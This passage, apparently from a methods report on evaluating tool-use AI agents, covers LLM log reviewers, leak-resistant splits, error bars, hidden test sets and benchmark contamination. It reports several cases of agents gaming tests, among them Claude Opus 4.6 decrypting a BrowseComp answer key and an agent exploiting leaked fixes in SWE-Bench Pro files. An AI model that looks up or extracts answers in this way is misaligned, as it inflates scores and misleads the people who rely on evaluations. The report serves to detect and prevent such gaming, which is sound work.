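A language model used to review logs can also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behavior in a finished log is much easier than completing a long task. This is plausible, but only a comparison with human judgments can show how well a particular rubric works.

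Such a comparison can measure precision, the share of flagged cases that people confirm, and recall, the share of real cases that the reviewer flags. Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, because checking a flagged passage takes much less time than searching long logs for missed cases.

| Reviewer and behavior | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instruction violations on AssistantBench (49 flags) | 87% | Not measured |
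| GPT-5, checking of results on CORE-Bench (31 flags) | 100% | Not measured |
| GPT-5, wrong arguments in tool calls on τ-bench (36 flags) | 94% | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, answers found online, Medbullets | 100% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, answers found online, MedQA | 95% | Not measured |

The last two rows come from Wang and colleagues. Their recall figure is imprecise because it apparently rests on about a dozen real cases. If it is roughly right, the reviewer missed about one leak in six, and the counts of found answers are slightly too low.

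Kapoor and colleagues did not check the gaming rubric in this way. Its precision may well be lower because looked-up answers are rare, whereas GPT-5 flagged instruction violations in 45% of successful AssistantBench runs and 67% of failed ones. If 20 of 2,000 runs contain a looked-up answer, and a reviewer catches 17 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, about 20 of the 37 flags are wrong. People can check 37 runs by hand, but a leakage rate based on the raw flags would be almost twice the true one.

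Missed cases are harder to find. Hamin and Edelman warn that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating. If 1% of the unflagged runs contain a leak, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed closely on instruction violations in AssistantBench (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but agreement between two reviewing models doesn't rule out missed cases, because both can overlook the same ones.

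### What a log cannot show

Reviewers can find copied examples and looked-up answers because both appear as text in the log, which doesn't record what a model absorbed in training. If an agent booked Mia Li's flights without searching for any, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect memorization. But an agent that had memorized the correct booking could still make every search, and its log might look the same as that of an agent that worked out the answer. Under the rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, reviewers should flag models that seem to have memorized the exact question and solution in training, but this can catch only cases where the log shows signs of memorization.

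Even looked-up answers are hard to trace for some commercial agents. Wang and colleagues could see which pages Gemini visited and what it answered, but not its search steps, so they could not tell how it used a page that contained the answer.

The log of a single run also does not show how many versions a developer tried before the reported one. If a team tests 20 scaffolds on the 50 airline tasks and publishes the logs of the best, those logs may be complete and free of leaks even though picking the best of 20 has inflated the score. Reviewers would need the logs of all 20 versions, or at least a record of every time the team used the test set, to detect this.

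## How to build splits when tasks share tools

Benchmark developers can prevent many leaks by separating the test material before anyone trains or tunes a system, so that reviewers don't discover them in the logs after the runs are spoiled. Because tool-use tasks share tools, developers can't simply set some aside at random. Suppose they want to test whether an agent can use a new `book_reservation` tool. A task for the customer Mia Li needs that tool, but it also needs `get_user_details` and two search tools, which the agent may have practiced on other customers. A holdout of such tasks tests a mixture of new and familiar tools.

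### A procedure for splitting

Developers should first write down the claim the test score has to support, because that claim determines what to hold out.

| The system can handle | Unit to hold out | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| New requests of a familiar kind | Task | Another customer who books a flight |
| New kinds of request with familiar tools | Task template | Every task about a cancellation |
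| A new tool | Tool | Every task that calls `book_reservation` |
| A tool with an unfamiliar function | Group of tools | Every task that calls any booking tool |
| A new service with its own tools | Domain | The whole airline desk |

A new tool may still have a familiar function. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that practice in searching for products on Amazon should help an agent search for songs on Spotify. In an additional test, they held out all the tools for three functions at once.

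A benchmark can support several claims if it has a test group for each. AndroidControl, a collection of phone demonstrations presented in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), has test groups for unseen apps, unseen tasks and unseen app categories. These groups overlap, so their scores are not independent.

Next, developers assign each whole unit to one side of the split so that similar tasks stay together. AppWorld's 750 tasks, for example, come from 250 scenarios, each with three similar instructions for different simulated users, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025). If a developer put a random 20% of the tasks in the test set, about 96% of them would share a scenario with at least one task outside the test set.

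A fixed rule for splitting tasks keeps developers from choosing convenient test tasks. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a hash function to turn each task's identifier into a number that looks random but never changes, then uses that number to assign 20% of tasks to the test set. If developers hash the template's name instead, all tasks made from that template end up in the same set.

Two templates can still produce nearly the same request, so developers also have to remove exact and near duplicates from the training side. In ToolBench's pool, Chakraborty and colleagues removed 1,916 items with a similarity threshold of 0.95 but 11,800 with a threshold of 0.90. Repeating the main comparison at both thresholds is worthwhile, because one result in their study reversed at 0.90.

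To support a claim about new tools, developers must remove every training item that has a held-out tool as its label, and preferably every item that mentions one. They should give the system the descriptions of held-out tools only at test time. They should also publish the identifiers of everything they excluded, so that other teams can apply the same split. Chakraborty and colleagues released the reason for each removal and a fingerprint of the list of held-out tools, without republishing the requests themselves.

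### Why random tools leave almost no clean test tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks and 60 tools. Each task needs three different tools picked at random, and the developer holds out 12 tools. The chance that a task avoids all 12 is

(48/60) × (47/59) × (46/58) ≈ 0.505

and the chance that it uses only held-out tools is

(12/60) × (11/59) × (10/58) ≈ 0.006

This gives the following expected counts, rounded to whole tasks:

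| Held-out tools in the task | Expected number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 152 |
| One | 119 |
| Two | 28 |
| Three | 2 |

About 146 tasks, nearly half the benchmark, use both held-out tools and other tools. Holding out more tools doesn't solve the problem. If 30 of the 60 tools were held out, about 36 tasks would use only held-out tools, about 36 would use only the other tools, and 229 would use both.

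No way of handling the mixed tasks is satisfactory. If the developer trains on them, the training data shows each held-out tool in use about 15 times. If the developer discards them, only two test tasks remain.

Putting tasks that mix familiar and new tools in the test set keeps the new tools out of the training data, but the score is then a poor measure of performance on tasks that need only new tools. Suppose an agent uses a familiar tool correctly 95% of the time and a new one 80% of the time, and passes a task only if all three calls are correct. It would pass 51% of tasks with three new tools, but about 70% of the 148 tasks with at least one new tool.

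Fang and colleagues chose this last option. In their tests on AppWorld and FTRL, a second tool-use benchmark, a task counts as unseen if it needs at least one held-out tool. One of their trained models scored 70.8% on AppWorld's familiar tasks and 61.2% on the unseen ones. On FTRL, the same kind of model scored 38.7 on familiar tasks and 61.2 on unseen ones. New tools are unlikely to make a task easier, so FTRL's 32 unseen tasks were probably easier for other reasons. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't measure how much unfamiliar tools lower scores. Comparing two systems on the same group is safer.

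Biologists face the same problem when they predict whether two proteins interact, because a test pair may share both proteins, one, or neither with the training data. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that reports results for these three classes separately. Results can differ greatly depending on the split. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, one model's score for telling true pairs from false ones fell from 0.955 on the original split to 0.543 on the strictest, where 0.5 is chance. Tool-use benchmarks can likewise report separate scores for tasks with different numbers of held-out tools.

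### Splitting by domain

No tasks are mixed if tasks that share tools go on the same side of the split. Suppose the same 300 tasks and 60 tools fall into ten domains, each with 6 tools and 30 tasks, and no task uses a tool from another domain. Holding out two domains again removes 12 tools, but leaves 60 clean test tasks, 240 tasks for development and no mixed ones.

Real domains overlap more than this. A user may ask an agent to find an address in an email and send a gift there. *Trace2World* (2026), which builds simulated phone apps for training agents, avoids tasks that mix held-out and training apps. It set aside ten apps, one from each domain, before generating any tasks. Tasks that combine two apps use only training apps, and each test task in the held-out apps uses only one app. As a result, the benchmark cannot test whether an agent can combine a new app with a familiar one. It also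 tests new apps in familiar domains rather than new domains, because the other apps in each domain remain available for training.

A few general tools, such as a calculator, may appear in tasks throughout the benchmark. Developers can keep these tools on both sides of the split if they list them and limit the claim to the remaining tools. If the tools have no obvious grouping, developers can look for groups of tasks that share few tools and drop the tasks that connect them. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, a paper on software for biological data, proves that finding the best such split is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The software instead uses clustering and an approximate search, which is usually enough for a benchmark.

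Sometimes no good grouping exists. Park and colleagues split GAIA2 by simulated user, but they found no natural groups in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and divided its 89 tasks at random. This was reasonable, but their Terminal-Bench result therefore supports a claim about new tasks rather than new domains.

### The cost in precision

A score from 60 test tasks is imprecise. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends almost 13 points in each direction. Holding out more domains makes the score more precise but leaves fewer tasks for development.

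For comparing two agents, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n)

Here n is the number of tasks and K the number of runs per task. ω² measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each agent's result varies between runs of the same task. The next table assumes that each agent's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks and that the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6.

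| Domains held out | Test tasks | Tasks left | Standard error, one run | Detectable gap, one run each | Detectable gap, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 270 | 9.1 | 33 | 17 |
| 2 | 60 | 240 | 6.5 | 23 | 12 |
| 3 | 90 | 210 | 5.3 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 4.1 | 15 | 8 |

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, having calculated that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions even with no variation between runs. That calculation uses 1/9 for ω², but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730. Most tool-use benchmarks have far fewer questions than either figure.

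### What repeated runs and paired comparisons can repair

Repeated runs reduce only the noise in the agent's own behavior. Under the same assumptions, four runs of each task lower the standard error on 60 tasks from 6.5 to 4.6 points, and no number of runs can lower it below 3.7. The remaining error comes from which 60 tasks the developers happened to write. A common mistake is to treat the 240 results from four runs as 240 separate tasks, which would understate the standard error as 3.2 points.

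When two agents attempt the same tasks, an analyst can make a paired comparison by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and computing the standard error of the mean difference. Suppose both agents pass 24 of 60 tasks, both fail 21, only the first passes 10, and only the second passes 5. The first agent leads by 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.1 points without pairing and 6.4 points with it. Pairing requires no extra runs, but even with the smaller standard error, the lead could easily be due to chance.

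### Clustered intervals and rotated domains

These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but an agent that misunderstands one airline rule may fail several airline tasks. If results within a domain have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error for two domains of 30 tasks each rises from 6.5 to 10.1 points. Adding more tasks to the same two domains would never bring it below 7.9 points, because the score would still depend on which two domains were chosen.

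A clustered standard error takes this into account. For each cluster of related tasks, the analyst counts how many more or fewer tasks the agent passed than its overall average predicts. If D_c is this number for cluster c, then Miller's formula is approximately

SE = √(ΣD_c²)/n

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Existing statistical methods can correct this, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) offers both paired and clustered comparisons.

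But a clustered interval needs many clusters. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 30 tasks in one held-out domain and 10 of 30 in the other. Each count differs from the average by five tasks, so the clustered standard error is 11.8 points. If the agent passes 15 in each, the standard error is zero, which is implausible for so few tasks. With 172 held-out tools, Chakraborty and colleagues could cluster their intervals by tool. With two domains, developers should report both scores and say that they cannot estimate how much scores vary between domains.

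Rotating the held-out domains addresses this more directly. The developers divide the ten domains into five pairs, and in each of five rounds they build the system without one pair and test it on that pair. Every task is then used for testing once, and the result covers ten domains instead of two. With the same correlation of 0.05, the standard error falls from 10.1 to about 4.5 points, though this slightly understates the error because the five systems share most of their training data.

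Rotation requires five times as much training, and it estimates how well a method of building systems works, rather than how well one finished system works. Rotation also works only if each round starts from scratch. A training program can do that, but a person who has read the failed airline runs in round one will remember them in round two. A fixed holdout is therefore safer for scaffolds that people write by hand.

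### Validation tasks, worked examples and memories

A validation set must differ from the training material in the same way as the test set does. If the test domains have new tools, the validation domains need new tools too. Otherwise, developers choose the version that works best with familiar tools, which may not be the best with new ones. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten candidates worked best for familiar tools and thirty for new ones. The ten-domain example would therefore use six domains for training, two for validation and two for the test.

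Park and colleagues followed this principle with GAIA2. They trained on one simulated user's tasks, chose a scaffold using a second user's tasks, and tested on the tasks of three other users. The chosen scaffold scored 72.3% on the 65 validation tasks and 62.0% on the 300 test tasks. As in HarnessOpt-Bench, selection and easier validation tasks may both have contributed to the gap, but either way, the validation score would have been a poor forecast of performance for new users.

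Worked examples in a prompt must also come from the training split. When Kapoor and colleagues optimized an agent on HotpotQA in 2024, they collected candidate examples from 50 training questions, used 50 others to choose among the resulting prompts, and measured the final score on 200 questions from a separate evaluation set.

The risk is greater when software picks the most similar example for each new task, because that example may be a near copy of the task with its answer. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* checks for this by confirming that the examples and the test items come from different articles. The equivalent check for tool use is to confirm that the examples and the test tasks come from different templates. If the claim is about new tools, the examples must not call a held-out tool either, because even one correct call shows the model how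 to use it.

Developers should build an agent's memory from training tasks, freeze it before the test and restore it to that state before each test task. An agent that keeps learning during the test could solve one of three sibling tasks in AppWorld and reuse the solution on the other two. That may be a useful ability, but it is different from solving new tasks with what the agent learned in training, and the score will depend on the order of the tasks.

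### Whether small teams can afford a holdout

A small team with only 300 tasks may object to holding out 60 of them for a score with a standard error of 6.5 points. The objection is correct about small differences. If two agents are three points apart, no holdout the team can spare will reliably show which is better, and the team should not claim to know.

Large failures are easier to detect. When Chakraborty and colleagues added shared requests to a tool index, accuracy on unused tools fell by 26 points. Under the assumptions in the table, 60 tasks with one run per system would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. Repeated runs make the test more sensitive without adding tasks. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost just under $2 each on average. At that price, ten runs of two agents on each of 60 tasks would cost about $2,200.

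If a team only needs to show that its agent handles new requests at the same airline desk, it can hold out templates and doesn't need a new domain. After recording the final score, the team can train the version it ships on all 300 tasks, including the 60 test tasks, as long as it never uses those 60 to score that version.

### Generated tasks

Language models and programs can easily write thousands of tasks, but these contain less new information than their number suggests, so they may not remove the shortage. A thousand tasks from ten templates, for example, are still ten clusters. Developers should therefore split the templates, tools or apps before generating tasks, so that variants of one template do not end up on both sides of the split.

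Tasks from the same generator also share patterns, such as typical phrases, a fixed order of steps or a certain level of detail. If one generator writes both the training and the test tasks, a system can score higher by learning these patterns, and the holdout will not expose this. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a small Qwen model on generated office tasks and tested it at three distances from the training data.

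| Generated test tasks | Before training | After training | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of task and same tools | 53% | 99% | 98% |
| New kinds of task, with distracting extra tools | 52% | 81% | 60% |
| An online shop with new tools | 74% | 83% | 35% |

A team that reported only the first row would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. Even the results on the shop may overstate the model's ability, because the shop belongs to the same artificial world and follows the same rules about when to ask the user for confirmation.

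After Kovalenko and Redchych added public training data in which the assistant often declines a request, their model learned not to call tools. It still did almost perfectly on their own generated office tasks, but its accuracy on one part of an outside benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Filtering out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8%.

ToolBench is a more extreme case, since ChatGPT wrote its requests from the tools' own descriptions. For the STUN-Bench queries on held-out tools, ToolBench's released retriever ranked a correct tool in its top five 97.4% of the time. On the independent collection of tools, it did so 0.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% for simple word matching. The retriever was trained on the held-out tools, which helps explain the 97.4%, but not why it does worse than word matching on the independent collection. It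 must have learned something specific to ToolBench, such as the style of the requests or the layout of the tool descriptions.

Generating the test tasks with a different model and different instructions reduces the problem, although two language models may still share habits that real users lack. Requests from users, or from people who have not read the tool descriptions, are a better test. If a team can write only 60 tasks by hand, it should use them for the final score and generate the training tasks with a model.

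## Keeping test sets hidden, renewing them and reporting their use

Carefully separating test tasks from training data protects a test set only until model developers see the tasks. If a team publishes its 60 hand-written tasks with their answers, other teams can tune on them. Benchmark developers can delay such tuning by hiding the answers or the whole tasks, and they can replace tasks that have become known.

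Much of the evidence on these protections comes from coding benchmarks. This evidence is relevant to tool use because coding agents also use tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and because public answers can leak in the same way whether they are corrected programs or flight bookings.

### Private answers behind a submission server

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general assistants but withholds the answers to 300 of them. (The released files contain 165 validation questions with answers and 301 test questions without.) A team runs its agent on the test questions and uploads the agent's answers to a server, which scores them against the hidden ones.

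Withholding the answers keeps them out of training data and search results, unless someone posts them. But the test questions are public, so a developer can still solve them by hand. People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for each of the simplest and 17 for each of the most complex. At that pace, someone could answer the 300 test questions in 30 to 85 hours, store the answers in a scaffold and score about 92%. A developer is more likely to read transcripts of the agent's test runs, notice where it gets stuck and fix those places, which is also tuning on the test set.

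Hiding the questions as well prevents both, but requires the organizers to run every agent themselves. When organizers receive only answers, they cannot tell how an agent produced them. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*, for a benchmark of about 450 data-analysis questions, therefore lists every new entry as unvalidated. The organizers then work with the submitting teams to try to validate entries that reach the top ten.

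A server also creates work for honest teams. In *Request Submission Permission*, lliangchen asks GAIA's organizers for access because the server rejected the team's account as unauthorized.

### Limits on submissions

Developers can use every score a server returns to choose among versions of their system. On a 300-question test, the highest score among 20 equally good versions would be about five percentage points too high if the scores were independent. Organizers can slow this overfitting by limiting submissions, but a daily limit still allows many over a long contest. DrivenData's *Will there be a hidden private test set*, a forum thread about a general machine-learning contest, gives a limit of three a day, or 90 a month.

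In that contest, the organizers automatically count each participant's best submission on the hidden data as the final one. One participant objected that this rewards people for submitting more often. The objection is correct, because the organizers then use the hidden scores to select the winner as well as to measure it. Participants could instead name one submission before they see any hidden scores.

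GAIA's leaderboard has a similar weakness. It lists only the best of its developers' runs, whereas their paper averages several runs where possible.

Organizers can also keep more secret than they need to. In *Test set size and final submission selection*, Adilours asked the organizers of another contest how many test cases there were, to judge which score differences were just noise, but they declined to say. The number of cases doesn't reveal any answers, so organizers lose little by publishing it.

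### Why careful evaluators use public questions

Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose team found the leak in τ-bench's examples, relies on public tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran 23 combinations of scaffold and model on GAIA's 165 validation questions. They also used the public part of AssistantBench, where some agents came across the answers online.

Other researchers explain why they chose the validation set. *SCOPE* (2025), which presents a method for improving prompts, uses it because the test answers are not public. GAIA's server can score a finished agent without revealing the answers, so hidden answers are an obstacle only for methods that need them while running. *Agent KB* (2025), a shared memory for agents, needs them because its feedback steps depend on the correct answer. The paper also points out that most earlier work reports validation scores, so using the same questions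 makes the results comparable.

Each choice is understandable, but together they have made the validation set a second test set that everyone can tune on. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) reports that people similarly often refined their systems on the test tasks of SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark. It therefore provides 100 practice tasks from five separate software projects, each chosen to resemble a project in its test set.

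Evaluating agents against GAIA's hidden answers is feasible. *XferAgent* (2026) has agents build memories from the validation tasks, then freezes those memories before the agents attempt the 301 test questions.

*Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, an announcement by the investor Red Cell Partners, reports that an agent scored 70.3% on the validation set and nearly 67% on the test set. The comparison is reasonable because both sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels. But the gap of about three points is smaller than its standard error of 4.5 points, so it is compatible with either no overfitting or a moderate amount.

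### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when both the tasks and the answers are public. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. An agent receives a bug report and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) gives two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

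The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that was not in the bug report.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI does not report for what share of tasks this happened, so the test cannot show how many points contamination added.

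The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has seen the fix is more likely to pass a test that requires an unstated detail. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

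Later scores suggest the same. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that run covered all 500 problems, the model passed at least 57 of the roughly 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details well, or some of the faults may have been less serious than the engineers thought.

Evaluators could use faulty tool-use tasks to check for memorization. If an agent often passes τ-bench tasks whose answer keys violate the airline's policy, it may have memorized the keys, though it may also just be bad at following the policy.

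### Marker strings, passwords and encrypted logs

After this audit, OpenAI recommended that benchmark developers protect published datasets with passwords, and that model developers strictly filter their training data using canary strings. A canary string is a unique random text that benchmark developers put in every file so that model developers can find marked documents and remove them from their training data. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a marked file.

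Adding a marker takes almost no effort, but it works only if model developers run the filter and every copy includes the marker. A blog post that described Mia Li's correct booking but left out the marker would pass the filter. So would a new dataset like ToolRet-train, which contains hundreds of ToolBench's test queries, unless its developers had copied the markers too.

A password on a test set keeps out programs that collect web pages for training. It protects less well against an agent searching for answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, decrypted an answer key during a BrowseComp test. *MCP-Flow* (2025), which trains agents to use many tools, instead removes "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from agents' search queries. This blocks the most obvious searches, but an agent can still find a page with the answer by searching for the subject of the question.

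Logs need protection too, because a complete log usually contains the task and may contain the answer. Evaluators can encrypt the logs they publish and give the password to reviewers who ask for it. But fewer people will then read the logs, so a leak like the one in τ-bench's examples may take longer to find.

### New tasks at set intervals

A model cannot have trained on tasks written after its training data ended. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applies this idea to coding with a continually updated benchmark. The best system solved only 19.25% of the tasks, and the methods tested scored much higher on the original SWE-bench. Overfitting could explain the gap, but the new tasks may also be harder.

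A more informative comparison is within the new benchmark, where the best system solved 22.96% of tasks from software projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Familiarity with the SWE-bench projects is a plausible explanation for the gap. This suggests that developers of tool-use benchmarks should add new tools as well as new requests, because new requests alone will not show whether a system depends on familiar tools.

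Users can supply new test material. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines functions and prompts from experts with others from users. User contributions are less likely to share the style of a single task generator, which was a problem in ToolBench, but developers still have to check each one.

Renewing a test set takes a lot of time when people write the tasks. Mialon and colleagues estimate two hours of annotator time per GAIA question, including checks by two more annotators. At that rate, 100 new questions a year would take 200 hours. About a third of the GAIA questions needed corrections or had to be dropped. Mialon and colleagues suggested updating GAIA every year, but in October 2026 *XferAgent* still reported scores on the 2023 test set.

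Another objection is that scores from different years are not comparable if the new tasks are harder. Developers can estimate the difference in difficulty by running a few old agents on both the old and new test sets. These agents should predate the old set, so that nobody could have tuned them on it. If they score about six points lower on the new tasks and a recent agent scores 15 points lower, difficulty probably does not explain the other nine points.

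Live tools cause a related problem because they can change while the tasks stay the same. More than half of the calls to ToolBench's services failed within months, and a web page can lose the fact needed to answer a GAIA question. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues chose sources likely to last and often specified the date of a page. Recorded tool responses are more stable, but they cannot show whether an agent can handle the current service. Developers can measure how much the tools have changed by rerunning one fixed agent at regular intervals. The agent should use a model with downloadable weights, since a provider may change a commercial model without notice.

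### A second secret set

Developers can also keep a second set secret and use it only to check scores on the first. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 programming tasks into three parts:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private projects that belong to startups.

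SWE-Bench Pro takes tasks from open-source projects with strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it under the same license. These licenses were expected to discourage model developers from training on the code. OpenAI's checks found some contamination, but less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The next table compares scores on the public and commercial sets. The first six rows come from Deng and colleagues, who apparently applied the same limits to every run. The last four come from the benchmark's official leaderboards, as Morph listed them in September 2026, and those runs all used the mini-swe-agent scaffold.

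| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
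| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model did worse on the private code, but this does not prove overfitting, because the commercial tasks may be harder. Even within the public set, success rates ranged from below 10% on some projects to above 50% on others.

Differences between the models' gaps are better evidence, since all the models were tested on the same two sets. GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's, about twice the standard error of that difference. However, these two models have the most extreme gaps of the last four, and GPT-5.4 may just be weaker at the kind of software that startups write.

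The limits on each run also have to match when scores on two sets are compared. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public set with a limit of 250 steps, 33.6 points above its 9.1% on the commercial set. With a limit of 50 steps on the public set, the gap is 8.5 points.

Keeping a set secret does not help if the test environment contains the answer. Morph describes a report from March 2026 that SWE-Bench Pro's task files included each project's full history, including the later fix. An agent using mini-swe-agent and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21% of 100 test tasks. It is unclear whether the leaderboard runs used a version of the scaffold without this flaw, so the scores in the last four rows may be too high.

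The held-out set would be a better check than the commercial one because it resembles the public set. If tasks were independent, the gap between a system's scores on the 731 public and 858 held-out tasks would have a standard error of about 2.5 points at a success rate near 50%. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, results on the held-out set will not appear on the public leaderboards. The comparison would be less precise on small tool-use benchmarks such as τ^τ-bench, where 53 public and 53 private tasks would give a standard error of almost 10 points.

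A second set also wears out once developers start changing systems because of their scores on it.

### Errors in secret tests and providers who see the tasks

Keeping a test set hidden prevents outsiders from correcting its errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and later audited its public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while a second review judged 249 broken. In one task, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the tests required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to Morph, Scale released a new public set of 642 validated tasks in September 2026.

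No outsider could have done the same for the 858 held-out tasks, although they may well have similar faults. GAIA has the same limitation. Hugging Face's *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, a discussion page for the dataset, lists several reports of wrong answers in the validation set, but users cannot check the test answers.

Benchmark developers can partly solve this by letting a few outside auditors read the secret tasks in confidence. They can also publish a random sample of the tasks and replace it with new ones. If 30% of the sample is faulty, a similar share of the remaining tasks is probably faulty too.

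Another objection is that a test is no longer secret once an evaluator sends it to a commercial model, because the provider receives every task. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, uses a separate "semi-private" set for such tests and requires providers not to retain the data. An evaluator usually cannot verify that a provider has complied.

A stricter solution is to run the whole system offline. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that submissions to the 2024 ARC Prize competition ran on Kaggle without internet access. Offline testing rules out models available only through their provider's service, and a tool-use benchmark would also have to simulate its tools. Evaluators who want to test commercial models have to accept some exposure, so they should send each secret task as rarely as possible and retire it after a while.

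### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a score better if they know how the developers used the test set. For example, Morph describes a team that solved 570 of the 731 public tasks (78%) in a submission to SWE-Bench Pro but asked Scale not to publish the result. The team disclosed that it had written seven of its fixes after seeing earlier attempts at the same tasks fail. Without those seven, the score would fall by only one point. But 371 of the entries also contained traces that matched later public versions of the code or public tests, which casts doubt on half of the result.

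*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper about a company's agent, reports 803 validation runs on GAIA in seven rounds. The researchers searched the logs for web addresses known to contain GAIA answers. They state that they have not yet submitted the agent to the hidden test and promise to publish that score whatever it is.

For an airline agent with 60 test tasks, a useful report could look like this:

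| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Which data informed which choice | The team wrote the prompt using 30 training tasks and chose the model using 20 validation tasks. |
| How many versions it scored on the test set | Two. The paper gives both scores and explains why the team made a second version. |
| What it excluded | The team removed 14 training examples that called a held-out tool, and two faulty test tasks before the first run. |
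| Scores on seen and unseen tools | The agent passed 32 of 40 tasks with familiar tools and 10 of 20 tasks that required a new one. |

The number of versions should include those the team abandoned. If the team removes faulty tasks after seeing the results, it should report the score with and without them. It should also report scores for familiar and new tools separately because an average can hide a large difference. The agent in the example passes 70% of all tasks, but only half of those that require a new tool.
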